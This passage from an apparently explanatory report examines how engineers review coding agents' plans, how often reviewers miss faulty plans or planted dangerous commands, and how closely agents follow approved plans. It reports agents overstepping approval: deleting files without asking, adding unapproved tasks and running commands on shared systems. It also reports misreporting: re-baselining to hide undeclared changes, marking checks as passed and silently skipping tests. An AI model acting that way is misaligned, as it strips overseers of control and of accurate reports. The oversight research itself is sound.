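These participants did far better than those in the everyday tasks. They wrongly rejected about 12% of the search program's plans, all of which were sound. If they rejected GPT-4o's sound plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones, compared with 13% in the study by He and colleagues. This is probably because everything needed to check a robot plan is on the page, so a patient reader can trace each move. The catch rate for coding plans probably varies too. Reviewers are likely to catch a step that contradicts an earlier one more often than they notice a file that the plan leaves out.

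Another approach is to make reviewers question the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. They put a wrong step in one plan, left an essential step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, some had to imagine the most important step failing, some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

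The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that imagined a failure accepted it most often. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, however, Ghosh and colleagues report that people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than the control group. The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups and also which tasks people found harder. It may have counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case the two results agree and the prompt helped. Until someone checks, the experiment is weak support for adding a prompt to look for assumptions to plan review.

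### The nearest evidence from engineers

None of these experiments tested engineers on coding plans. The closest evidence comes from *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024), a study of engineers at the software company Atlassian who used an internal agent called HULA on real work. HULA, built on GPT-4, listed the files to change and wrote a plan for each. The engineer could edit the plan, ask for a new one or approve it.

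Over two months in 2024, HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. It then generated code for 376. Engineers opened pull requests for 95 and merged 56, so about 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description. In a separate test without help from engineers, HULA picked exactly the right files for 15% of 369 completed Atlassian tasks.

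Engineers seem to have approved many plans that weren't very good, but these numbers aren't enough to confirm it. An engineer may have corrected a plan before approving it, and some abandoned tasks probably had a sound plan and bad code. Approving a plan also let the engineer see some code, which they could then discard, so a curious engineer might reasonably approve a doubtful plan to see what happened. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports a later total of about 900 merged pull requests, which is evidence of use but not of how well engineers judged the plans.

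Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could not calculate an error rate because they did not have experts grade the plans independently of the engineers' verdicts. No other published study of coding plans appears to have done this either.

At Atlassian, an engineer still read the code after the plan review and could catch a fault that the review had missed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes some who check the plan instead of the code, because it is less work and they assume that the agent will follow the plan. One developer prepares tasks that the model can "blindly follow". For developers who work this way, tests may be the only check left after a reviewer misses a fault in the plan.

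### What a 39% rejection rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. But rejection rates also depend on how many plans or prompts deserve rejection. Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

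The rejection rate is the share of plans that are faulty times the rate at which reviewers catch them, plus the share that are sound times the rate at which reviewers wrongly reject them. Anthropic published only the total, 39%, which very different situations can produce, as these invented figures for 100 plans show.

| Situation | Faulty plans | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Faulty plans among the 61 approved |
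| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewers, mediocre agent | 40 | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| Careless reviewers, poor agent | 70 | 35 | 4 | 35 |
| Fussy reviewers, good agent | 10 | 5 | 34 | 5 |

More than half of the approved plans are faulty when the reviewers are careless and the agent is poor, compared with about one in fifteen when the reviewers are careful. A team that knows only its rejection rate cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

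Anthropic also doesn't define "rejection". Claude Code's approval menu lets the user approve the plan or keep planning, so the 39% may include every plan that someone sent back with a comment. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* offers only "revise" and "approve", so a reviewer can withhold approval only by requesting changes. Some of these requests aren't prompted by a fault in the plan. The engineer may have remembered another requirement or preferred a different design that was no better.

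If requests for changes count as rejections, one task can produce several rejections before an approval. Users could then reject 39% of plans even if every task ended in an approved plan, after an average of 1.6 versions. At Atlassian, by contrast, a plan that an engineer corrected by hand and then accepted counted as approved. The same judgement about the same plan could therefore count as an approval in HULA and a rejection in Claude Code, so the two companies' rates are not comparable.

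### The planted command

Anthropic has directly measured one error rate, but for permission prompts rather than plans. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

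The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had run.

These results call for caution, partly because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to protect. The study was also done for Anthropic, which published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so the company had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The study reports only how often testers missed a dangerous command, not how often they or the classifier blocked harmless ones in the experiment, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

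The usual explanation for results like these is habituation, in which people who approve many harmless prompts stop reading them. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly might have been more likely to meet the command late. Habituation within a session also can't fully explain the results, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have had the habit before the session, or may not have thought that checking commands was their job.

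### Whether plan review becomes a habit too

Reviewers should habituate to plans more slowly than to permission prompts. A session with 50 prompts might contain only one or two plans. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and concerns the design, which engineers tend to have opinions about, whereas a prompt interrupts them for approval of a shell command. People also still turn down 39% of plans, so they have not begun approving every one.

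But that rate is an average over many users, and a team considering supervising its agent less is unusual because, by its own account, it has seen a long run of good plans. An engineer who has approved 50 in a row has reason to expect the next one to be fine, so it is easy to skim it. Engineers who run several agents at once also have more plans to read and less time for each.

So the approval rate may rise because the agent is writing better plans or because the engineers are reading them less carefully, and the record doesn't show which. Engineers would be most likely to read less carefully when the record looks most convincing. No study appears to have measured whether this happens with plans. The study by He and colleagues had only six plans per person, which is too few to show it.

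A team could use Anthropic's method to measure how often its own reviewers catch a bad plan. It would plant a realistic fault, such as a missing step or an omitted file, in some real plans and mix these into the engineers' normal reviews. It would also need some plans that an expert had confirmed as sound, to count wrong rejections. Someone would have to withdraw each plan with a planted fault after the verdict, before the agent could act on it.

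Such a test needs many plans to give a precise estimate. If engineers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The team would also have to repeat the test from time to time, because a catch rate measured in the first month may no longer hold after a year of good plans.

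## Whether agents build what they planned

Even after an engineer approves a sound plan, the agent may skip a step, change the order of steps or edit something the plan never mentioned. Three studies from 2026 measured how closely coding agents follow written plans and instructions. None used plans that an engineer had approved, but they are the closest evidence on how well a plan predicts the resulting code.

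### Why a plan is only advice

A language model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text in its input at that moment. When the engineer approves the API-key plan, the plan is near the end of that text. Forty actions later, tens of thousands of words of source code, command output and the model's own reasoning may follow it, and the newest item may be an error message from a failing test. Nothing enforces the plan, so the agent carries out step 4 only if the plan still influences the model's choice.

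For this reason, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans "advisory". They suggest several reasons why agents depart from plans. Models tend to make less use of earlier material as the context grows. They also choose each action mainly in response to the latest result, so fixing an error can take priority over the larger plan. A model that learned in training to fix bugs in a certain way may keep doing so regardless of the plan.

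### Scoring adherence

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model fix bugs in a codebase. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan.

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patching: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: rerun that test and write new ones to check the fix.

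They collected 21,120 runs with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on real GitHub issues from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They tested eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations on the standard plan. The variations were leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, running the project's existing tests at the start and end, adding a summary of changes, moving patching before reproduction, and repeating the standard plan every five steps.

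A program labelled each action with its phase, and three scores then compare the run with the plan.

- The phase score is the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- The order score looks at when each phase first appears. It is the length of the longest series of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- The fidelity score is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It is 1 unless the agent does some kind of work that the plan doesn't include.

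The overall score is their geometric mean:

adherence = (phase × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent reads the code, patches it and submits the result without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. It has carried out two of the four planned phases, so its phase score is 0.5. It did those two in the right order, but the order score is also 0.5 because it divides by all four planned phases. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity score is 1. The overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Liu and colleagues show a run like this, in which the patch did not fix the bug.

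Skipping a phase therefore lowers an agent's score twice, while extra work lowers it only slightly. An agent that follows the whole plan and also runs the existing tests scores 4/5 on fidelity and 0.93 overall. A bigger limitation is that the scores don't measure what happens inside a phase. An agent that edits the wrong file, or forty files instead of two, is still counted as "patching" and can score a perfect 1.

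### Whether adherence helps

The models followed the standard plan in quite different ways. The table's last column compares each model's adherence on the issues it solved with its adherence on those it didn't. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adherence were unrelated to success.

| Model | How it followed the plan | Adherence on solved issues |
| --- | --- | --- |
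| Devstral-small | All phases in order, plus a good deal of unplanned work | Higher (p = 0.00001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The least closely, often skipping or reordering phases | Higher (p = 0.032) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Almost no unplanned work, but often skipped or reordered phases | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.60) |
| GPT-5 mini | Usually skipped reproduction, especially on easy issues | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.285) |

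Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps all the agents, but this comparison supports that conclusion for only two of the four. The comparison is also hard to interpret because GPT-5 mini, for example, followed the plan more closely on hard issues, which it was more likely to fail anyway.

Changing the plan gives better evidence of whether agents follow it. Every model solved fewer issues without a plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which went through most of the same phases anyway, and larger for the DeepSeek models.

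A poor plan did more damage than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left this phase out, and they solved notably fewer issues with the incomplete plan. An engineer who approves a plan with no testing step may therefore get less testing than if the agent had never planned. Some of the damage didn't come from bad planning, though. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues when the plan left out reproduction, but it did the same on 413 issues when the only change was a request for a summary at the end, so that model seems to have been fragile.

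Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more issues. But adherence to the plan rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so better adherence can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. A team could try something similar by telling its agent to reread the plan file after each step.

On SWE-bench Pro, plan adherence dropped by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. If agents stick to plans less on harder work, then adherence on easy tasks is a poor guide to adherence on hard ones. But the result comes from only 31 issues. Liu and colleagues started with 266 Python issues, but the models could solve very few of them, so the researchers kept those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

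The study has two larger limits. Its plan is a generic workflow, the same for every bug, and doesn't specify files or a design, whereas an engineer in plan mode approves a much more specific plan. The four models are also well behind today's best, which may follow plans more closely.

### Plans written for the task

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* comes closer to plan mode, because each model wrote a plan for the task it was given. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. In the most relevant setting, the agent received its own plan as text and chose its actions one at a time. A program checked whether every plan step it could match to an action appeared in the planned order, ignoring extra actions in between.

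On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the agent kept to its plan in 25% of runs with DeepSeek, 24% with Qwen and 12% with Gemma. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% across three benchmarks, which is too high for coding. Agents kept to the shortest plans in 33–48% of runs, and to plans of six or seven steps in 4–16%.

This is a strict test, since one missing step fails the whole plan. If an agent had a 75% chance of keeping each step, it would keep all of a three-step plan 42% of the time and all of a seven-step plan 13% of the time. The results for DeepSeek and Qwen were roughly in line with these figures. So agents may fail on longer plans because there are more steps to miss, not because they lose track of the plan.

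It is also hard to tell whether an agent has followed a specific plan. Two people judged 100 runs from another of the benchmarks, which simulates household tasks, and agreed on only 71. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checking program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was much higher, with a kappa of 0.99, when Liu and colleagues had people label actions with generic phases. The figures for coding tasks are therefore rough, but they would have to be very wrong for agents to be following most of their plans in full.

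The researchers also wrote programs that control the order of work and hand the agent one part of the plan at a time. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Best version with enforced order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 18% | 22% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Giving the agent a plan as text helped only Qwen, while enforcing the plan helped all three models. But the enforced version also splits the task into subgoals for separate workers, which could explain the gain by itself. It solved more issues than any other version, even though DeepSeek and Qwen completed only 16% and 27% of their planned steps before the runs ended. Both models completed 100% of their steps in another version, but that version let the agent rewrite the remaining steps as it went, so the figure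 is weak evidence that they followed their original plans.

The researchers also had a language model score the plans, and on the household tasks the scores barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). But most plans scored close to full marks, so there was little variation to correlate with success.

### Standing instructions in real projects

Many projects keep a file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. Like an approved plan, these instructions reach the model as text. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against real commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. For each instruction, such as a rule about naming methods, a language model wrote a small script to test whether a commit followed it.

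Instructions had an average compliance rate of 59.8%, but few were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Voria and colleagues point out that spot checks are therefore a poor way to measure adherence. An engineer who sees that an agent followed three rules learns little about whether it followed a fourth.

Some of this split probably comes from the measurement. Half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and a quarter had only one, which can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%. Small samples don't explain all of it, because 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other. The scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 71% tested the right thing. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction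 as a requirement, and a script like that would fail nearly every commit. Many other scripts passed a commit whenever they found nothing to check. Both faults push the results towards the extremes.

Agents complied with instructions about testing 49% of the time on average, compared with 64% for instructions about how to write the code, and this difference held up in every analysis. So an engineer comparing a change with its plan might start with the tests.

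### Useful and harmful departures

Agents are sometimes right to depart from a plan. Devstral-small went on writing a reproduction test first when the plan told it to patch first, which is usually the better order. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction mostly when the issue description already showed where the bug was. And every model solved some issues without a plan that it had failed with one. In those cases the standard plan had required a reproduction test, the model had written a wrong one, and it had then kept changing its patch to satisfy the bad test. (It may also have remembered some of the fixes from training.)

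*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses the same adherence scores to study a system that monitors an agent and corrects it when it violates its plan. The system's advisor also suggested some unplanned work, such as extra regression tests. The researchers consider this work beneficial even though it lowers the fidelity score. Liu and colleagues likewise advise against training agents to maximise adherence, and suggest treating a low score as a reason to look more closely.

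Other departures leave the engineer with work to undo. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, has a category for unrequested changes that includes edits to unrelated files and changes that users have to revert. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) scores from 0 to 100 how far a change drifts from what the developer wanted. Unrequested changes raise the score only if they are risky or clearly out of scope. A change that deletes functionality can score 76 or more.

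That is a sensible way to grade code that someone will read, but it is too lenient for a team deciding whether to stop reading, because someone has to review a departure to know whether it was beneficial. Such a team should record separately whether each departure was beneficial and whether the agent disclosed it before acting, since an agent that makes a good change without disclosing it may later make a bad one the same way.

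### Comparing the API-key plan with the change

To compare a change with its plan, an engineer needs the plan to list the steps, files and tests. Abubakar and colleagues recommend that tools include these three sections in plans by default. The engineer also needs a fixed starting point, normally the last commit before the plan was approved. Running `git diff --name-only` against that commit lists every committed file that has changed.

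An agent shouldn't be the one to compare its changes with the plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes an audit of agents' work under approved plans. At least three times, the agent in charge took a new baseline that already contained changes from outside the planned tasks, so a later comparison would not have shown them. It also recorded some checks as passed despite undeclared changes.

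Suppose the agent has finished the approved version of the API-key plan and reports that all tests pass. The engineer goes through the diff and the command log.

| In the plan | What the agent did | Engineer's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add an `expires_at` column | As planned | Accept |
| Store the expiry date with each cached lookup and check it on every request | Cut the cache time from ten minutes to one instead | Needs fresh approval |
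| Test a key that expires while it is in the cache | Left the test out | Send back |
| Rehearse the undo on a copy of the database | Nothing in the diff or the log | Send back |
| Not mentioned | Added a test for a badly formatted date | Accept |
| Not mentioned | Changed a date function that the invoices also use | Needs fresh approval |
| Not mentioned | Ran the migration on the team's shared test database | Flag, and find out who it affected |

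A list of changed files would have caught only the date function. The agent edited the cache code, as the plan says to, but its shortcut, a shorter cache, lets an expired key keep working for up to a minute and makes the service look up keys in the database much more often. The agent also left out the one test that would have failed with the shorter cache. The migration on the shared database appears only in the command log, because running a command on another machine doesn't change any file in the repository.

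*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar check on a real build with 26 acceptance criteria. An automated reviewer found that one criterion had code but no linked test, and blocked the merge. The missing test comes from a single build, but it fits the weaker compliance with testing instructions that Voria and colleagues found.

### When the plan needs fresh approval

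A change to the plan is material if it could have altered the reviewer's verdict. For API keys, that includes any change that affects when a key stops working, who has access, what happens to stored data, which other features depend on the code, or how to undo the release. Dropping a planned test is also material. Moving a function to a different file or adding a test usually isn't. Writing these categories into the plan helps keep the agent from stopping for every small departure.

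The agent should stop before it makes a material change. In the cache example, it would send back a third version of the plan that proposes the one-minute limit and gives the reason, perhaps that storing the date means changing the format of every cached entry. The engineer might well accept this, since a minute's delay may be fine for most customers. But the reviewer asked for the cache to be fixed, so the agent shouldn't settle the question alone.

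Approval also has to be explicit and apply to one version of the plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes an audit in which the people in charge replied to the agent by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. A reviewing agent later reported as a serious finding that nobody had approved the new tasks, and that one of them left a decision to the agent carrying it out. In the same project, the people approved deleting one batch of files, and the agent then deleted similar files in two rounds without asking.

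If the engineer accepts the third version, the record should include that verdict alongside the earlier ones and list the departures from the plan that led to the third version.

### What the comparison misses

An agent can follow every step of a plan and still write faulty code. The API-key plan says that a key expires at the end of the chosen day in the customer's time zone. Suppose the agent edits the right files and writes all the planned tests, but uses the server's time zone by mistake. The tests pass because the test customer is in the same time zone as the server. A customer in Auckland would have a key that expires at the wrong hour, and an engineer who only checks that each step was done would not notice.

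Comparing the change with the plan also won't reveal anything the plan left out. For example, an older part of the service might have its own code for checking keys, which neither the agent nor the reviewer knew about. The plan doesn't mention that code and the change doesn't touch it, so the change matches the plan exactly even though the older code still accepts expired keys.

Some steps leave no trace in the files. Voria and colleagues had to exclude instructions such as "run the linter" because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it. A command log helps, but it can show only that the agent ran the undo script, not whether anyone checked that the right keys had stopped working.

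The level of detail in a plan also affects how well an agent seems to follow it. An agent can hardly depart from a plan like "update the key-handling code and add tests", but a detailed plan for the same change gives it many ways to do so. If a team's measured adherence rises over several months, the agent may be following its plans more closely, or its plans may have become vaguer.

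## How a record of plans and results is kept

Because vague plans are easy to follow, a team can't interpret figures on how closely its agent follows plans unless it has kept the plans. Few open-source projects do. Of the 85 plan files that Abubakar and colleagues found on GitHub, 78 appeared in only one commit each, so there is no earlier draft to compare them with. The version history also doesn't show whether an agent or a developer wrote a plan, or whether anyone used it. A team that wants to judge its agent has to record, as the work happens, each draft of a plan, who wrote it and whether it was used.

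### One entry

Suppose the engineer accepts version 3 of the API-key plan, with its one-minute cache limit, and the team merges the change with the time-zone mistake still in it. The entry for that task might look like this.

| Field | API-key entry | Why the team needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task class and code area | Feature with a database migration; login and access | Results on form fields don't carry over to migrations |
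| Model and tool versions | Planning model, coding model, tool version, settings | An update can change the agent, and one model may plan while another codes |
| First plan | Full text of version 1, with the commit the agent started from | Only this version is entirely the agent's work |
| Reviewer and time spent | Engineer's name, 14 minutes | A quick approval is weaker evidence than a careful one |
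| Faults by severity | One blocker, three major, two minor | "Returned" could mean a lockout or a spelling mistake |
| Final plan | Version 3 | The engineer compares the code with this text |
| Departures | Cache time cut without asking, one test and the undo rehearsal skipped, date function changed, migration run on a shared database | They show how well the plan predicted the code |
| Tests and code review | All tests passed; reviewer asked for the missing cache test | They show which faults the later checks caught |
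| Later reverts | None | A team that reverts a change may never write a fix for it |
| Escaped defects | Day 40: a customer's keys in Auckland expired at the wrong hour | No other field covers faults that passed every check |

The time a reviewer spends on a plan is a simple check on whether they read it. The plans that Abubakar and colleagues found averaged 876 words, or about three and a half minutes of reading, so a reviewer who approves one after twenty seconds probably hasn't read it all. A long time is weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been away from the screen.

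*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, record which version of a plan an approval covers. Each approval is a receipt that records the person, action, target, exact version, scope and time, and whether an agent has already used it. Test results carry a version too, and when a new commit arrived after an approval, the workflow blocked reuse of the old results. The record format is a useful model, but the paper's audit covers only 26 work items and five pull requests, too few to provide failure rates.

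Session logs already contain much of this information. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions saved by two logging tools, SpecStory and Entire.io, which recorded the developer's prompts and the agent's replies, edits and commands. Such a log should preserve the first plan and most departures from it. An engineer still has to grade the faults, and someone has to come back months later to add any defects, a step teams are probably most likely to skip.

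### How long to wait before calling a change good

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents for 30 days each. They found that 22.9% of the pull requests had a later fix that changed at least one of the same files. People and a language model then checked whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced, which reduced the share to 4.5%. Half of the fixes came within the first week.

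*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 repositories. Fixes came fastest in the first few weeks. By 180 days, bug-fix commits had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of the lines written by people.

A team could therefore enter a provisional result after 30 days and a final one after 180. How long to wait also depends on when people use the code. If every customer picks an expiry date a year away, nobody will notice for a year that keys expire at the wrong hour, so the team should count the days for that change from when the first keys expire.

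There is no good substitute for waiting to see whether a merged pull request needs a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same when they were merged as those that didn't. Within a repository, the only useful sign was the number of commits. A pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

The team should decide in advance what counts as a defect, because that choice can determine the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same merged code in 88 defensible ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code, but only 3 did once they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together.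 One commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so a team should count faulty changes rather than faulty lines.

Searching commit messages for words like "fix" isn't reliable either. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules poorly matched people's judgments of why a commit changed the code (a kappa of 0.38), while language models' classifications matched them about as well as two people's judgments match each other.

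Each fix also needs a link to the change it repairs. In the study of follow-up fixes, 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' code came from the same agent that wrote the code. Without the link, an agent that breaks something and then repairs it has two good plans and two merged changes on its record.

### Four measures

A team can calculate four rates from these entries. In the table, a serious fault is one the reviewer graded as a blocker or major.

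| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans approved unchanged | First plans that the reviewer approved as written | First plans that a person reviewed |
| Plans with a serious fault | First plans with at least one serious fault | First plans that a person reviewed |
| Executions with a material departure | Executions with at least one material departure | Executions that someone compared with the approved plan |
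| Merged changes with an escaped defect | Merged changes with a verified defect found during the waiting period | Merged changes whose waiting period is over |

The API-key task adds to every numerator except the first. The customer in Auckland noticed the fault on day 40, so the change would count as good if the team stopped looking after 30 days.

The last denominator leaves out recent changes because their defects have had less time to appear. Suppose 40 changes have completed the waiting period and two had defects, a rate of 5%. If the team adds 60 changes that it merged last week, the rate drops to 2% although nothing has improved. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded such changes, which removed about half of their Claude Code sample.

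An escaped-defect rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, ideally with changes that people made to the same code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, in the repositories where they could compare the two, agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix. Cruder counts can mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company where developers opened a bug fix within a week about five percentage points more often after an AI-labelled pull request than after their other pull requests. They also opened a pull request for a new feature more often, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than fixing more bugs in particular.

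### Why approvals can rise when the agent hasn't improved

Suppose 30 of every 100 first plans have a serious fault, and reviewers approve all the sound ones unchanged. If they catch 24 of the faulty plans, they approve 76% of plans unchanged. If they get tired and catch only nine, they approve 91%. The second measure also improves, falling from 24% to 9%, because it counts only the faults that reviewers find. A team that tracks only these two measures would think its agent had improved. The fourth measure should get worse, unless tests or code review catch what the plan reviewers missed.

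Approvals also rise when the tasks get easier. The best evidence comes from pull requests. *AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories, and most of the studies below use parts of it. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, compared with 71% of all their changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports the same pattern for a single agent, Codex, with an acceptance rate of 92% for documentation and 83% on average. If a team gives its agent more documentation work, the agent's approval rate will probably rise, so the team should calculate each measure separately for each task class.

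Some approvals may also be a matter of habit. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for performance problems, projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Agents may simply suit some projects better than others, but the study also compared Copilot fixes that maintainers had merged with ones they had closed, in both cases without writing anything. The two groups had similar descriptions and amounts of changed code, but the merged fixes came from projects that had already merged 13 Copilot pull requests, against 1.5 for the others. This is consistent with earlier approvals making the next one easier, but doesn't prove it.

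### What merging, rejecting and reverting measure

Studies of AIDev usually count a merged pull request as accepted and one that maintainers closed without merging as rejected. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) uses these definitions and leaves out pull requests that are still open. Acceptance and rejection rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes. For example, the overall merge rate is 71%, but *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had rejected 46% of agents' bug fixes. That study left out Codex, which has a high acceptance rate and wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests behind the 71%.

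A rejection often isn't the agent's fault. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or a change that someone else had already replaced. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Leaving out rejections without review comments can change the results. According to the summary of earlier work in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), code that didn't work was the main reason among rejections with review comments, while a broader sample also contained many duplicates and pull requests that reviewers had abandoned. Engineers reject plans for similar reasons, so the record needs a separate label for plans cancelled because the task was no longer needed.

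Whether a pull request was merged isn't a clean measure of the agent's work either. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer changed the code directly. Together these made up 15.4% of the merged pull requests they read, but 59% of Copilot's and under 1% of Codex's. The difference may reflect how people use each tool as much as the quality of the code, because a developer can correct an agent's work before opening the pull request, when the researchers would not see it.

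Reverts are a stronger sign of trouble, but they are rare and lead to different conclusions from other measures. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code, yet projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines were 1.42 times as likely as human lines to disappear in a revert, but the plausible range ran from about half as likely to three and a half times as likely. A single team will have even fewer reverts.

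### The results a team never sees

A team can check whether its plan reviews predict good code by comparing the verdict on each first plan with what happened when the agent built that plan. Here is an invented example with 100 plans.

| Verdict on the first plan | Good code | Faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved unchanged (70 plans) | 63 | 7 |
| Sent back or rejected (30 plans) | Unknown | Unknown |

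The second row is empty because the agent didn't build those plans. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. A bank has the same problem, since it can only learn whether people repay loans if it lends to them.

The gap is easy to overlook because most of the 30 tasks get finished. Suppose the reviewer corrects all 30 plans, and the agent then writes good code for 27 of them. The team has 90 good changes out of 100 and may conclude that the agent is right 90% of the time. But if the team stops reviewing plans, the agent will build all 100 plans as first drafted. Even if it otherwise behaves as before, the number of good changes could be from 63 to 93, depending on how many of the 30 faults mattered. If nobody had found the time-zone mistake, the API-key task would count among the 27, even though the agent's own plan would have locked out every existing customer.

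No team seems to have published a record that links each plan's verdict to what later happened to the code. The 2024 study of Atlassian's HULA agent by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues comes closest, but it reports only how many tasks reached each stage. HULA wrote code only after an engineer approved the plan, so the 94 plans that engineers didn't approve have no result. The published totals also don't separate plans that engineers had edited from the rest.

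### Filling in the missing results

The simplest remedy is to grade the agent's first draft of a plan before anyone corrects it, and to base the agent's record on that grade. This keeps the reviewer's improvements out of the agent's score. The grade still relies on the reviewer's opinion, because nobody has tested whether the faults the reviewer found would have caused any harm.

To test that, the team can have the agent build some of the rejected first drafts in isolation. It picks the plans at random, since engineers would otherwise choose the most interesting ones. The agent starts from the original commit, uses the same model and settings, and works on a throwaway branch with no access to shared systems. An engineer then runs the tests from the corrected plan and reviews the code. If the agent built 10 of the 30 rejected plans and four produced good code, the best estimate for all 30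 would be 12, and the total would be 75 good changes out of 100 instead of 90. (How far a sample that small can be off is a question of probability, which the next section takes up.)

These trial builds never reach customers, so they can't reveal the kind of defect that shows up on day 40. A fair comparison uses only approved plans' results from the same tests and reviews.

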